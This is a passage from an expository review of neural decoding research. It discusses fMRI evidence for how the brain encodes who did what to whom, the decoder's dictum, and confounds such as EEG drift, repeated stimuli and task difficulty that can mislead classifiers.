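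The second experiment used less emotional sentences, which crossed four nouns (man, girl, dog and cat) with five verbs (chased, scratched, bumped, approached and blocked). No noun appeared twice in a sentence, which left 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 events. Each of the 25 participants read about every event six times, again in a mixture of active and passive sentences. One classifier was trained to identify the agent and another the patient. Both were trained on four of the verbs and tested on the fifth, so learning a separate pattern for each sentence would not help. For example, they might have to identify the agent of "the dog chased the man" after training on no sentences about chasing.

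Classifiers could decode the agent from one part of the temporal region, along the upper bank of the superior temporal sulcus, and the patient from a neighbouring part, on the side of the superior temporal gyrus. Neither area allowed them to decode the other role. Frankland and Greene compared the two areas to data registers, the places in a computer's processor that hold the current values of variables. But the accuracies were barely above the 25 per cent chance level. Lalisse and Smolensky put the gain over chance at no more than one percentage point in either area, or fewer than four extra correct answers in 360 trials.

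A classifier can name the agent above chance without any information about roles. A region with a purely additive code would register a dog and a man but not which of them did the chasing. A classifier that simply picked one of the two would be right half the time, which is twice the chance rate. The evidence for roles in this experiment is therefore that the two areas favoured different roles. A purely additive code would make agents and patients equally decodable, and a stronger response to agents would make agents easier to decode in both areas.

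### One region for agents and another for patients?

Frankland shared his data with Lalisse and Smolensky, who doubted that the two areas were so specialised. In an area that mainly carries information about agents, a classifier trained to decode only patients could miss a weaker signal about them, because it treats all the variation due to agents as noise.

They therefore modelled each scan as the sum of an agent pattern and a patient pattern. To decode the agent of a sentence in which the dog was the patient, they kept the dog as the patient and tried each of the four nouns as the agent. The noun whose predicted pattern correlated best with the scan was the answer. If an area carries no information about patients, including them in the model should not improve the decoding of agents. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with asterisks for those significantly above the chance level of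 25:

| | Agent, modelled alone | Agent, with patient in the model | Patient, modelled alone | Patient, with agent in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Agent" area | 25.6 | 26.1* | 25.6 | 26.3* |
| "Patient" area | 25.9 | 26.0* | 26.5* | 27.3* |

Including the other participant raised accuracy in every case and made both roles decodable in both areas. Lalisse and Smolensky conclude that the patterns for agents and patients overlap, as in a distributed code, and that the comparison with registers is wrong. They describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Even the best result, 27.3 per cent, amounts to only about eight extra correct answers per person.

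A code with no roles at all would also produce this overlap. Suppose the scan for a dog chasing a man is just the dog's pattern plus the man's. Once the model has accounted for the dog, the man is the obvious candidate for the other noun, whichever role is being decoded. To test whether the patterns were specific to roles, Lalisse and Smolensky swapped them, using the patient patterns to decode agents and the agent patterns to decode patients. If the brain's pattern for "dog" is the same in both roles, the swap should not affect decoding.

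Accuracy after the swap was between 25.1 and 25.8 per cent, not significantly above chance in either area. That suggests some difference between the roles. But when Lalisse and Smolensky pooled the voxels from both areas, the patient patterns did decode agents significantly above chance, at 25.9 per cent. They call the evidence for role-specific patterns "equivocal", which seems right because the whole effect is only a percentage point or two. The mirror-image sentences are better evidence that the region distinguishes roles, since a code without roles could not distinguish them.

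Other results on separate areas are mixed. *Man Bites Dog*, Frankland's doctoral thesis (Frankland, Greene and colleagues, 2015), reports a third experiment with the same layout of agents and patients. But Anderson and colleagues (2018), who modelled the meanings of words in sentences, found that the same temporal, parietal and frontal regions encoded words in every grammatical position they tested, including subject and object.

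### A chaser or an agent

A role can be tied to one verb, like "chaser", or cover many verbs, like "agent". According to *Thematic roles*, a review of research on roles in language and thought (Rissman and Majid, 2019), psychologists mostly accept that people represent the first kind. The idea that people also have general categories such as agent has been more controversial, though Rissman and Majid find strong evidence for it. Frankland and Greene (2020), in *Two Ways to Build a Thought*, looked for both kinds in the brain, calling them narrow and broad roles.

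They combined six animals (moose, cow, hog, crow, goose and hawk) with eight verbs to make 6 × 5 × 8 = 240 sentences, such as "the cow approached the goose". The sentences were odd enough that a Google search found none of them. Each participant read every sentence once, in the active or passive voice, chosen at random. The analysis covered 48 people.

Instead of decoding the sentence from the voxels, Frankland and Greene used encoding models, which work in the opposite direction and predict each voxel's response from a description of the sentence. They compared three:

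| Model | Information about each animal | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns only | whether it appears | 6 |
| Broad roles | whether it is, for example, an agent or a patient | 24 |
| Narrow roles | whether it is, for example, an approacher or a thing approached | 96 |

The prediction is a constant plus the weights that apply to the sentence. Suppose that for some voxel the narrow-role model has learned a constant of 1.0, a weight of 0.5 for "cow as approacher" and a weight of 0.2 for "goose as thing approached". It then predicts 1.7 for "the cow approached the goose", even if that sentence was not in the training data. "The goose approached the cow" uses two other weights, and if they are −0.3 and 0.1, the prediction is 0.8. The nouns-only model has one weight for the cow and one for the goose, so it must predict the same response to both sentences.

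Frankland and Greene cross-validated the models by fitting them to 200 sentences from five scanning runs and testing them on the 40 in the sixth. For each voxel, they compared each of the 40 predictions with each of the 40 measured responses, which gives 1,600 squared errors. A model passed if its errors were smaller, on average, when the prediction and the response belonged to the same sentence than when they belonged to different ones.

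The test sentences were new combinations of parts that had appeared in training. "The cow approached", for example, would have occurred about four times, with other animals as the patient. A model can therefore pass only if different sentences share some part of their pattern. This rules out a purely conjunctive code for whole events, but the brain could still have a separate pattern for every combination of animal, verb and role.

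The models did best in different regions. These are the p-values from tests in which other participants' data determined the exact voxels. They are not corrected for the number of tests:

| Region | Nouns only | Broad roles | Narrow roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior-medial prefrontal cortex | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.008 |
| Left mid-superior temporal cortex | 0.47 | 0.078 | 0.41 |
| Part of the left hippocampus | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.04, worse than chance |

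The prefrontal result is the most convincing. This region, behind the forehead, was the only one that reached significance in a whole-brain search using a model that combined all these kinds of information. The combined model could also tell mirror-image sentences apart there. The narrow-role model's success is more impressive because it had only about four sentences from which to estimate each weight, compared with about 17 for the broad-role model. Having so few sentences per weight also makes the narrow-role model's failure in the temporal cortex less informative. The broad-role model also fell short of significance in that test, although a separate search of the region, corrected for the number of voxels, found a small cluster where it succeeded.

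In the hippocampus, sentences that shared a narrow role, such as "the moose surprised the hawk" and "the moose surprised the cow", produced less similar patterns than sentences that did not. Frankland and Greene suggest that the hippocampus gives similar events more distinct patterns so that memory does not confuse them, which is known as pattern separation. If they are right, a decoder that looks for a shared "moose as surpriser" pattern would fail in the hippocampus even though the region distinguishes the events very well. However, the effect was marginal in the corrected search (p = 0.055).

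Because Frankland and Greene chose active or passive voice at random, word order did not reliably indicate the roles, and models based on word order failed in all three regions. A general tendency to attend to agents is also an unlikely explanation. If the brain's response were the sum of its responses to the nouns, with a stronger response to the agent, the nouns-only model should have had some success, and it had none. The task did encourage people to think about roles, since a third of the sentences were followed by a question such as "Did the hawk approach something?"

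In a passive sentence, the agent is no longer the first noun, but it is still what linguists call the underlying subject. To separate meaning from grammar further, Frankland and Greene included verbs such as "surprised" and "noticed". The hawk is the grammatical subject of both "the hawk surprised the moose" and "the hawk noticed the moose", but the moose has the experience in the first and the hawk has it in the second. In the temporal region, a model that grouped animals by who caused the event and who was affected made successful predictions (p = 0.01), while one that grouped them by grammatical position did not (p = 0.16). But the difference between the two models was not significant (p = 0.14), so activity in the region may still reflect grammatical position.

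The study again predicted agents and patients from neighbouring places in the temporal region, in the same arrangement as before. But Frankland and Greene found no evidence that the two places differed in which role they favoured (p = 0.71), and they say these results do not support the claim that each area is specific to one role.

### Speaking instead of reading

*Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* (Giglio, Hagoort and Ostarek, 2024) applied almost the same method to people who were speaking. Dutch participants read a sentence such as "the surfer kicks the musician" one word at a time, with 150 milliseconds for each. They then did a short number task, to keep them from rehearsing the words, and said the sentence aloud from memory. Half the sentences were passive, so the person doing the action was not always named first. This matters because participants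 forgot the second noun more often than the first, so position probably affected how strongly the brain represented each person in the sentence.

The 16 nouns and 16 verbs made too many combinations to estimate a weight for each, so Giglio and colleagues sorted the nouns into athletes and musicians. The narrow-role model had weights for categories such as "musician as kicker". Models with and without roles all succeeded across a broad and largely overlapping network in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes. Giglio and colleagues compared the models across the whole brain and found no area where adding roles significantly improved the predictions.

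In six language regions on the left side of the brain, the narrow-role model did predict better than a model with only the nouns. But "musician as kicker" contains the verb as well as the role, so the advantage might have come from the verb alone. Giglio and colleagues checked this with a model that had a weight for each verb and no roles. Narrow roles improved on it only in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region long associated with grammar, and only while people were speaking. In another comparison, adding broad roles such as "violinist as agent" to a model with a weight for each noun did not improve its predictions.

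The problem with verbs affects the 2020 prefrontal result less, because Frankland and Greene found no sign there of a pattern for the verb by itself. But the Dutch study reproduced neither that result nor the hippocampal one. Of the three regions, only the left mid-superior temporal cortex encoded roles. Giglio and colleagues point out that their fast scanning weakened the signal from deep regions and perhaps from the prefrontal cortex, and that their categories may have been too coarse to reveal a code for individual nouns. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but the evidence that the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus encode roles now comes mainly from a single data set.

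A region that encodes the nouns but not their roles could still take part in binding. In *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain*, one area encodes the identity of each word, using the same pattern for "truck" whether the truck hits or is hit. Other areas represent the roles, and connections bind each word to its role. If the left mid-superior temporal cortex contains the role areas, a classifier should be able to decode a word's role there but not in the area that encodes its identity.

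### Agents and patients in videos

In a 2016 study that Giglio and colleagues discuss, Jing Wang, Marcel Just and colleagues tried to decode agent and patient roles from the brain scans of people watching short videos. In one video a rabbit punched a monkey, and in another the monkey punched the rabbit. Classifiers trained to tell whether a character, such as the rabbit, was the agent or the patient succeeded on a video held out of training. They also worked on people whose scans were not used in training, with a mean accuracy of 66 per cent, where chance was 50. Giglio and colleagues locate the signal in the left middle temporal gyrus, next to the area that Frankland and Greene had found using sentences.

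It is encouraging that sentences and videos lead to neighbouring areas despite being so different. However, roles are harder to separate from appearance in videos. A sentence in the passive voice can put the patient first without changing what happened, but a punch looks different depending on who throws it. The rabbit's arm shoots out when it is the agent, and its body recoils when it is the patient. A classifier could learn to detect which animal makes the first large movement, without needing an abstract representation of roles. Testing on a new video does not remove that cue if the attacker moves first there too, nor does testing on new participants, because they all see the same movements.

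Experimenters can control for position on the screen by showing each event in mirror image, so that the agent is on the left half the time. Attention is harder to control for, because viewers may look first at whoever is throwing the punch, and moving the eyes changes the image on the retina and therefore the activity throughout the visual system. A stricter test would train the classifier on events in which the agent moves more, such as punching, and test it on events in which the patient moves more, such as a guard standing still and blocking a runner.

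Behavioural experiments show that people can identify roles without seeing any movement. Rissman and Majid describe one by Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell, in which people saw a scene such as a girl pushing a boy for as little as 37 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes from one person to the other. They could still correctly say, more often than chance, whether the boy was performing the action or undergoing it.

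In a later experiment, people only had to find a person of a particular gender or shirt colour in each scene, so roles were irrelevant to the task. They still responded more slowly when that person's role had changed since the previous scene, from patient to agent or from agent to patient. Rissman and Majid conclude that people register roles even when nobody asks them to. Posture may account for part of the delay, because agents in such scenes tend to reach towards patients, so a change of role usually means a change of pose.

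## What information a linear classifier picks up from brain activity

A classifier that can tell from brain activity that the rabbit is punching the monkey may have picked up only which animal moved first, so its success doesn't by itself show that the activity represents who is acting on whom. The general inference from decoding to representation is called the decoder's dictum: if a classifier can decode some information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Ritchie and colleagues define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the brain because of that information, so the dictum is a much stronger claim than that the information is present.

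### The argument for the dictum

Neuroscientists who rely on the dictum seldom explain why it should be true, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning. If a classifier can distinguish the patterns for folding and carrying, the patterns contain information about which action the person saw. Conversely, if the brain encodes the action in those patterns, there must be some way to decode it, since other parts of the brain have to do so. But the classifier and the brain might still extract different information, so the argument needs two more assumptions. The first is that a pattern represents folding if folding reliably causes it and it is in a format the brain can use. The second is that a linear classifier resembles the brain's own decoding closely enough to test whether the brain can use that format. If both are true, the patterns represent whatever a linear classifier can decode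 from them.

The assumption about linear classifiers is the crucial one, and there are good reasons for it. Later visual areas can put the information from the retina into a more convenient format, but they cannot add to it. A powerful nonlinear classifier could do that reformatting itself and find the chair in almost any visual area, so its success would reveal little about the format there. A linear classifier can do much less reformatting, so its success is better evidence that the information is already in a convenient format.

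Ritchie and colleagues quote two strong statements of this view. By Kriegeskorte and Kievit's definition, a property "is explicitly represented" if a linear combination of the neurons' activities yields it. Misaki and colleagues add that a single unit receiving the activity pattern as input could extract linearly decodable information in one step, and they call such information "*directly* available".

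These statements are about neurons, whereas an fMRI classifier works with voxels. A little algebra helps to bridge the difference. Suppose that each voxel's value is a weighted sum of the activity of the neurons inside it. If r lists the activity of all the neurons and the matrix M gives each neuron's contribution to each voxel, then x = Mr, and the classifier's weighted sum is

w·x = w·(Mr) = (Mᵀw)·r

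In this idealised case, a linear classifier's weighted sum over voxels is also a weighted sum over neurons, so a single downstream neuron with the right connections could in principle compute it and use whatever the classifier decodes.

Real fMRI signals, which mainly reflect a region's input, fit this only roughly. A classifier can also combine voxels from opposite sides of the brain, even though there may be no neuron that receives input from both. The equation also implies that if all the neurons in a voxel contribute equally to its signal, the classifier has to give them all the same weight. A neuron that reads out the region could instead add one cell's activity and subtract its neighbour's. So even when the classifier and the brain extract the same feature, they may not use the same differences in activity.

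### Orientation, motion and faces

The primary visual cortex (V1) is a good place to check this because neuroscientists know a lot about how it works. Many of its neurons respond best to edges of a particular orientation, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns about two millimetres in scale. The voxels in a typical study are larger than that, so each should contain a mixture of preferences and respond about equally to every orientation. Yet classifiers decode orientation from V1 very well, and Ritchie and colleagues describe three competing explanations.

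Three explanations could account for how a classifier decodes the orientation of stripes from voxels in V1. First, a voxel may happen to contain a few more neurons that prefer vertical edges than horizontal ones, and a classifier can add up these small biases over many voxels. Second, orientation preferences vary with position on V1's map of the visual field, particularly in relation to the centre of gaze, which creates differences on a much larger scale than the orientation columns. Third, the classifier may detect activity caused by the edges of the whole stimulus, where the striped pattern meets the background. Only the first explanation relies on the columns, and the biases it describes depend on where the voxel boundaries happen to fall.

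A linear classifier can be accurate even when each voxel carries little information. Suppose a voxel's average responses to vertical and horizontal stripes differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. With normally distributed noise and a threshold halfway between the averages, this voxel alone gives the right answer 54 per cent of the time. If 100 such voxels are summed, with signs chosen so that their differences add, the total difference is 100 × 0.2 = 20 times the standard deviation of one voxel's noise. If the noise is independent across voxels, its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √100 = 10, so the difference is now two standard deviations and the accuracy is 84 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the small differences come from columns, the map or the edge of the stimulus, which is why Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "greedy".

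Motion is a more awkward case for the dictum. The motion area V5/MT+ includes the middle temporal area, where electrical stimulation biased monkeys' reports about the direction of motion. Most cells in the middle temporal area encode direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. But in a study by Seymour and colleagues, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, classifiers decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+. Later work found that V1 and its neighbours V2 and V3 have a bias in their responses to different directions that V5/MT+ lacks, and this seems to explain the difference in accuracy. V1 does contribute to the perception of motion, so its high accuracy is not spurious. But accuracy alone would wrongly identify V1, rather than V5/MT+, as the brain's specialised motion area.

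Classifiers can also miss information that is present in the brain. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (2015), Dubois, de Berker and Tsao compared fMRI with recordings from individual neurons in macaque face patches, areas that respond to faces. Both methods revealed the direction a face was pointing. In the patches towards the front of the brain, the neurons also carried strong information about whose face it was, but the fMRI classifier could not decode it. Discover magazine quotes their explanation that fMRI decoding depends on the "spatial organization of the variable being decoded".

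Suppose that in every voxel, half the neurons fire only for face A and the other half only for face B. The neurons distinguish the faces perfectly, but each voxel's total activity is the same for both, so a classifier that reads voxels can't tell them apart. If the two kinds of neuron were in separate clusters, some voxels would respond more to A and others to B, and the classifier would succeed, even though the neurons carry the same information.

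The accuracies for actor, verb and object in the folding experiment therefore can't show which part of an event the brain represents best. The classifiers did much better with the verb than with the actor, but the neurons might distinguish the four actors just as well as the three verbs, in an arrangement that is lost when each voxel averages over many neurons.

### Labels that coincide with something else

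A classifier learns to separate sets of recordings, and the experimenter names the sets. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, imagine a neuroscientist who decodes living from non-living things and then dies before reporting it. A colleague finds the pictures and scans but not the notes. All the living things in the pictures happen to be small and all the others large, so she labels the scans "small" and "large". Her classifier does just as well, because it is the same classifier with different names for its answers.

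Pictures of large animals and small tools would distinguish between these two interpretations. Gessell and colleagues reply that some other category could always coincide with the labels. That is true, but some version of this problem arises in every experiment, and most coincidences are too unlikely to worry about. The problem is serious only when the experiment's design creates the coincidence.

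Time is a well-documented example. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, and these drift slowly for reasons that have nothing to do with the stimulus. In a block design, the experimenter shows all the examples of one category in a row, so each category has its own stretch of time. Spampinato and colleagues used such a design to decode 40 kinds of object from EEG, with 82.9 per cent accuracy. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, repeated the experiment with one person, then ran it again with the pictures in random order. They did the same with video clips of 12 kinds of activity. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a linear support vector machine on recordings that still contained the slow drift:

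| | Pictures of objects | Videos of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| One category per block | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Random order, correct labels | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Random order, one arbitrary label per block | 100.0 | 100.0 |

For the last row, Li and colleagues gave every recording in a block the same label, although the person had been looking at a mixture of categories. The classifier still got every one of these meaningless labels right, because the test recordings came from the same blocks as the training recordings and it only had to recognise when each recording was made.

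Removing slow frequencies from the recordings reduced the problem but did not solve it. When each block contained only one object category, the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent after this filtering, but a small convolutional network still reached 60.5 per cent. When the pictures were in random order, the same network scored 2.1 per cent.

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that drift had inflated the original result. After filtering, they reported about 50 per cent accuracy for the 40 categories. They blamed most of Li and colleagues' drift on sessions of more than 23 minutes without a break, compared with about four minutes in the original experiment. They also tested recordings from the blank screens between blocks. Drift should have let a classifier assign each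 blank to a neighbouring block, but accuracy was only slightly above chance.

The blank screens are reasonable evidence that drift was weaker in the original data. But the 50 per cent figure still comes from test pictures shown in the same blocks as the training pictures. When Palazzo and colleagues showed the pictures in random order, with the correct labels, their accuracy was also at chance. They argue that rapid, random presentation suppresses the brain's response to the pictures.

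Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, used a slower random sequence, showing each picture for two seconds with a one-second gap. With 40,000 recordings from one person, their linear support vector machine reached 5.0 per cent accuracy, twice the chance level. So EEG seems to carry some information about which of the 40 objects a person is seeing, but much less than the block designs suggested.

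*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a data set in which people wrote each letter in its own block. The classifier mainly confused neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, even when the letters require different movements. That would make sense if people wrote the letters in alphabetical order and the classifier was partly decoding when each block was recorded.

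The instructions given to participants can also vary with the label. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) analyses recordings of people imagining either whole words or single speech sounds. A classifier identified the type of prompt 84 per cent of the time. If one class contains more whole-word prompts than the other, a classifier could therefore separate them without information about the sounds. When the analysis included only the single sounds, one effect fell from 2.9 percentage points above chance to slightly below it.

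Drift is less likely to explain the results with the folding videos, because every run contained all the combinations. As long as the order of the clips varied between runs, a classifier could not infer the verb from the time of a scan.

But those experiments did reuse clips, which is a different problem. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, measured the effect of reusing stimuli in EEG recordings from ten people who saw each of 72 pictures 72 times. The pictures came from six categories, such as human faces and fruit or vegetables. Kilgallen and colleagues rearranged them into 12 meaningless groups, each with one picture from every category. A linear classifier identified the group with 14.7 per cent accuracy when it had trained on other recordings of the same pictures. On new pictures it scored 8.3 per cent, which is chance.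 As with the nine-voxel brain, the classifier could give unrelated patterns the same label.

With the real categories, the same classifier's accuracy fell from 43.8 to 38.1 per cent on new pictures. Chance was 16.7 per cent, so most of its above-chance accuracy remained. The folding videos were repeated far less often, so repetition may have inflated accuracy less there, though EEG and fMRI results can only be compared roughly.

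Difficulty is harder to deal with because it can differ from person to person. Suppose Ann takes longer to recognise folding than carrying, and a region of her brain is more active the longer she takes. A classifier can identify folding in Ann from the extra activity. Bob finds carrying harder, so his classifier learns the opposite rule. If each classifier is right 70 per cent of the time, the average accuracy is 70 per cent. But if the region's activity is three units higher for folding than for carrying in Ann, and three units lower in Bob, the average difference is zero. The decoding analysis would detect information about the verb in a region that only tracks effort, while a conventional comparison of average activity would show no difference.

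Todd and colleagues drew attention to this kind of problem in 2013. Experimenters can reduce it by recording reaction times and removing the part of the brain activity that the reaction times predict. The viewers in the folding experiment did not respond, so there were no reaction times. The verb classifier also worked on new people, which could be explained by a verb that was harder for everyone but not by differences like those between Ann and Bob.

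### Large weights on voxels without a signal

A classifier can give substantial weight to a voxel that carries no signal, so its weights may not show what information it has picked up. In the earlier two-voxel example, voxel 2 only cancelled noise, but its weight was as large as that of voxel 1, which carried the signal.

A classifier can also leave out a voxel that carries signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two voxels that carry the same signal. A training method that favours using as few voxels as possible may pick one arbitrarily and give the other a weight of zero. Gessell and colleagues mention simulations by Anderson and Oates in which nearly any voxel could end up among the "most informative", however active it was.

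In 2014, Haufe and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically and showed how to turn the weights into a map of the signal. For a classifier with one weighted sum, the correction is

a = Σw / Var(w·x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each voxel varies and how much each pair varies together. The result, a, gives the change in each voxel that goes with an increase of one in the classifier's score. For the six scans in the earlier example, voxel 1 has a variance of 5/3, voxel 2 has a variance of 2/3, and their covariance is 2/3. With w = (1, −1), the two entries of Σw are

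voxel 1: 5/3 − 2/3 = 1

voxel 2: 2/3 − 2/3 = 0

The score has a variance of 1, so a = (1, 0). The average scan was (5, 2) for folding and (3, 2) for carrying, which confirms that only voxel 1 changes with the verb. The correction also works for the two voxels with the same signal, because the voxel with zero weight still rises and falls with the score.

Each entry of a is the covariance between one voxel and the score, divided by the variance of the score, so it can be calculated without the whole covariance matrix, which would have 1.6 billion entries for 40,000 voxels. But the resulting map shows where activity varies with the score, whatever drives the score. If the classifier has learned to detect drift or effort, the corrected map will show where the drift or effort appears.

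### Decoding binary codes from decimal digits

Even without such a coincidence, the brain may use different features from the ones the experimenter has in mind. A simulation with numbers illustrates this. Each whole number from 0 to 99,999 is written as 17 binary digits, which stand for a pattern over 17 voxels. For example, 70,000 becomes 10001000101110000. A linear model, fitted on 90 per cent of the numbers, predicts each binary digit from the number's five decimal digits (7, 0, 0, 0 and 0 in this example).

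For each of the remaining test numbers, the model predicts a binary pattern, and a program compares this prediction with the true patterns of all the test numbers. On average, the correct pattern matches the prediction better than about 70 per cent of them do, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model can therefore partly identify new numbers from their patterns, although none of the 17 voxels represents a decimal digit.

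This works because decimal and binary digits are related, and a linear model can exploit much of that relationship. The first binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so a first decimal digit of 7, 8 or 9 guarantees it and anything from 0 to 5 rules it out. Similarly, a model that describes events by their agents and patients could predict brain activity even if the brain instead encoded who moves first or who is to blame, since that is usually the agent.

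The simulation uses an encoding model, as Frankland and Greene did. Such models have a further ambiguity, because two of them can use different features and still make identical predictions, even when the brain's code is the same. For example, one model might add 0.5 to a voxel's predicted response if the cow is the agent and 0.1 if it is the patient. Another might add 0.3 whenever the cow appears, then add 0.2 if it is the agent and subtract 0.2 if it is the patient. The predictions match, but the first model describes two separate role patterns and the second describes a single cow pattern with an adjustment. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against taking a model's success as evidence for its particular features, an error they call the "feature fallacy".

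Comparing rival models helps when their predictions differ. In the prefrontal cortex, Frankland and Greene's data fit a model based on narrow roles better than one based on nouns alone. This is more informative than the success of a single model, but it doesn't rule out a model that nobody has tried.

### The defenders' reply

Few of these problems matter when researchers use decoding only to test whether a region's activity carries information about the stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas defend this use, noting that a classifier has to succeed on independent data, so mistaken statistical assumptions tend to lower its accuracy rather than produce false discoveries. A classifier can also combine many voxels, and so detect differences that disappear when researchers average activity over a whole region. Ritchie and colleagues agree that this is valuable, and cite a 2001 study in which Haxby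 and colleagues could distinguish faces from other objects even after excluding the area that many researchers regarded as the brain's specialised face module.

Some experiments aim only to find out where information is present. Williams and colleagues showed people objects away from the centre of their gaze, and decoded the objects' shape from the part of V1 that processes the centre. Signals about those objects don't reach that part of V1 directly from the eye, so they concluded that feedback from other areas had brought the information there. They didn't need to assume that this part of V1 represents shape.

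This defence works best for a positive result within one region. Dubois and colleagues' results with faces show that a negative result does not mean the information is absent, and the motion results show that comparing accuracies between regions can mislead. A positive result also needs a design that excludes drift, repeated stimuli and the other confounds, because testing on independent data does not help if those data contain the same confound.

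Kriegeskorte and Douglas go slightly further than Ritchie and colleagues in accepting that a suitably connected neuron could read out a linearly decodable feature. Ritchie and colleagues deny that decoding alone shows even that the brain could use the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas have the better case for recordings of individual neurons, provided the classifier has picked up the feature itself and not something that coincides with it. For fMRI, the caution of Ritchie and colleagues seems justified, because the classifier works on blood-oxygen signals averaged over many neurons.

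They disagree much less about representation. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also say that calling information a representation requires evidence that other regions read it out and that it affects behaviour. They add that experimenters should ideally test this by controlling the activity directly.

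## Whether the brain reads out what can be decoded

The folding experiment recorded no behaviour, so it could not show whether the viewers' brains read out what the classifiers decoded. When people or animals have a task, experimenters can check whether errors in the decoded pattern coincide with wrong answers. A stronger test is to change the activity and see whether the answers change.

### Correct and incorrect answers

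If the brain relies on a region's pattern to answer a question, a poor pattern should tend to produce a wrong answer. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, tested this while people sorted shapes into categories. They examined the retinotopic cortex, the early visual areas whose layout follows the visual field, and the lateral occipital cortex (LOC), which responds to the shapes of objects. Patterns in both contained information about the category. In the LOC, a classifier could decode the category when people answered correctly but not when they answered incorrectly. In the retinotopic cortex, the pattern was no stronger on correct trials than on incorrect ones. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some of these patterns.

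The brain could still be using the early visual areas despite the retinotopic result, since much of what the LOC receives passes through them. If mistakes arise at a later stage of processing, the early pattern will be equally informative on correct and incorrect trials. For example, nobody could sort the shapes without the retina, but its activity might be just as informative on the trials they got wrong.

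The LOC result is also ambiguous, because a lapse of attention could weaken the pattern there and separately make the person press the wrong button. The decision can also affect the pattern. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that neurons may predict an animal's choices because they receive signals from higher areas, rather than because they contribute to the choice. Ritchie and colleagues give examples from the primary visual cortex (V1), where activity has predicted whether people perceive a visual illusion. They doubt that V1 represents what people perceive in these cases, and suggest that early processing merely affects the later processing that determines what people report.

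The part of the LOC linked to behaviour seems to depend on the task. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* (2008) compared patterns with people's judgements of shape similarity. The patterns matched the judgements in pFs, one part of the LOC, but not in LO, another part. Williams and colleagues had found their link with performance in LO but not in pFs. The 2008 paper suggests that the results differ because Williams and colleagues used very distinct categories, while its own shapes differed only subtly.

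Comparisons between people are weaker evidence of readout than comparisons between trials. In *Decoding Visual Spatial Attention Control* (2025), classifiers decoded whether people were preparing to attend to the left or the right from activity in each of 16 visual areas. People with more distinct patterns also did better on the task, measured as accuracy divided by reaction time. But alert, motivated people may both do better and have clearer patterns in many areas, including ones that contribute nothing to their answers.

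Gessell and colleagues doubt that errors can reveal much about what a pattern represents. People make mistakes because they are confused or tired, or because their finger slips, and the experimenter rarely knows which. The labels can be ambiguous too. If a classifier trained on small living things and large non-living things puts a cow in the second group, it may have wrongly classified the cow as non-living or correctly classified it as large.

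### Distance from the boundary

Ritchie and colleagues agree that predicting behaviour is not enough, because a region can carry information that correlates with behaviour in a format that later areas cannot read. They propose combining decoding with a psychological model of how people make decisions. One version uses the distance between a brain pattern and the classifier's boundary, where the score is zero:

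distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier two-voxel example, w = (1, −1) and b = −2, so ‖w‖ = √2. A scan with values (5.5, 3.1) scores 0.4 and lies 0.28 from the boundary, while a scan with values (7, 2) scores 3 and lies 2.12 away. The classifier labels both "fold", but the second is a much clearer case.

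Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, similarly assumes that people compare noisy evidence with a criterion and take longer to decide when the evidence is close to the criterion. So if the brain uses the pattern roughly as the classifier does, a viewer who has to press a button when they see folding should respond faster to the second video.

Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues tested this prediction in two studies of people categorizing objects, one using fMRI and the other using magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In both, people responded faster to objects whose patterns lay further from the boundary. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the information in such cases is unlikely to be in the wrong format, since the format itself predicts the reaction times. They regard the results as promising but not sufficient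 to show what the patterns represent.

Researchers can also compare distances between brain patterns with people's judgements of similarity, without using a classifier. Sha and colleagues did this for pictures of animals and objects. In regions where the distances matched the judgements, a continuum from less to more animate explained the patterns better than a sharp division between animate and inanimate things. A classifier trained to separate animate from inanimate things would probably have succeeded with either arrangement, so its accuracy would not have shown which one fit better.

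These methods improve on accuracy alone, but they address whether the brain could use the pattern more than whether it does. An unused copy of the pattern would have the same distances, so it would predict reaction times equally well. Differences in clarity between videos can also produce the correlation. A video of a man folding a bedsheet with sweeping movements may be easy to recognise and may evoke a distinctive pattern in many visual areas, whether or not those areas contribute to the response. Comparing repeated showings of the same video would remove this problem, but not the effect of lapses in attention.

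A further difficulty, raised by Gessell and colleagues, is that an item's distance from a classifier's boundary measures how strongly it differs along the one dimension the classifier uses, not how well it fits the category. For example, a classifier might separate cats from dogs using only how friendly they are. A moderately friendly rabbit and a moderately friendly teddy bear would both fall exactly on the boundary, although the rabbit is much more like a cat or a dog. A very friendly teddy bear would lie far from the boundary and be classified as a dog with high confidence.

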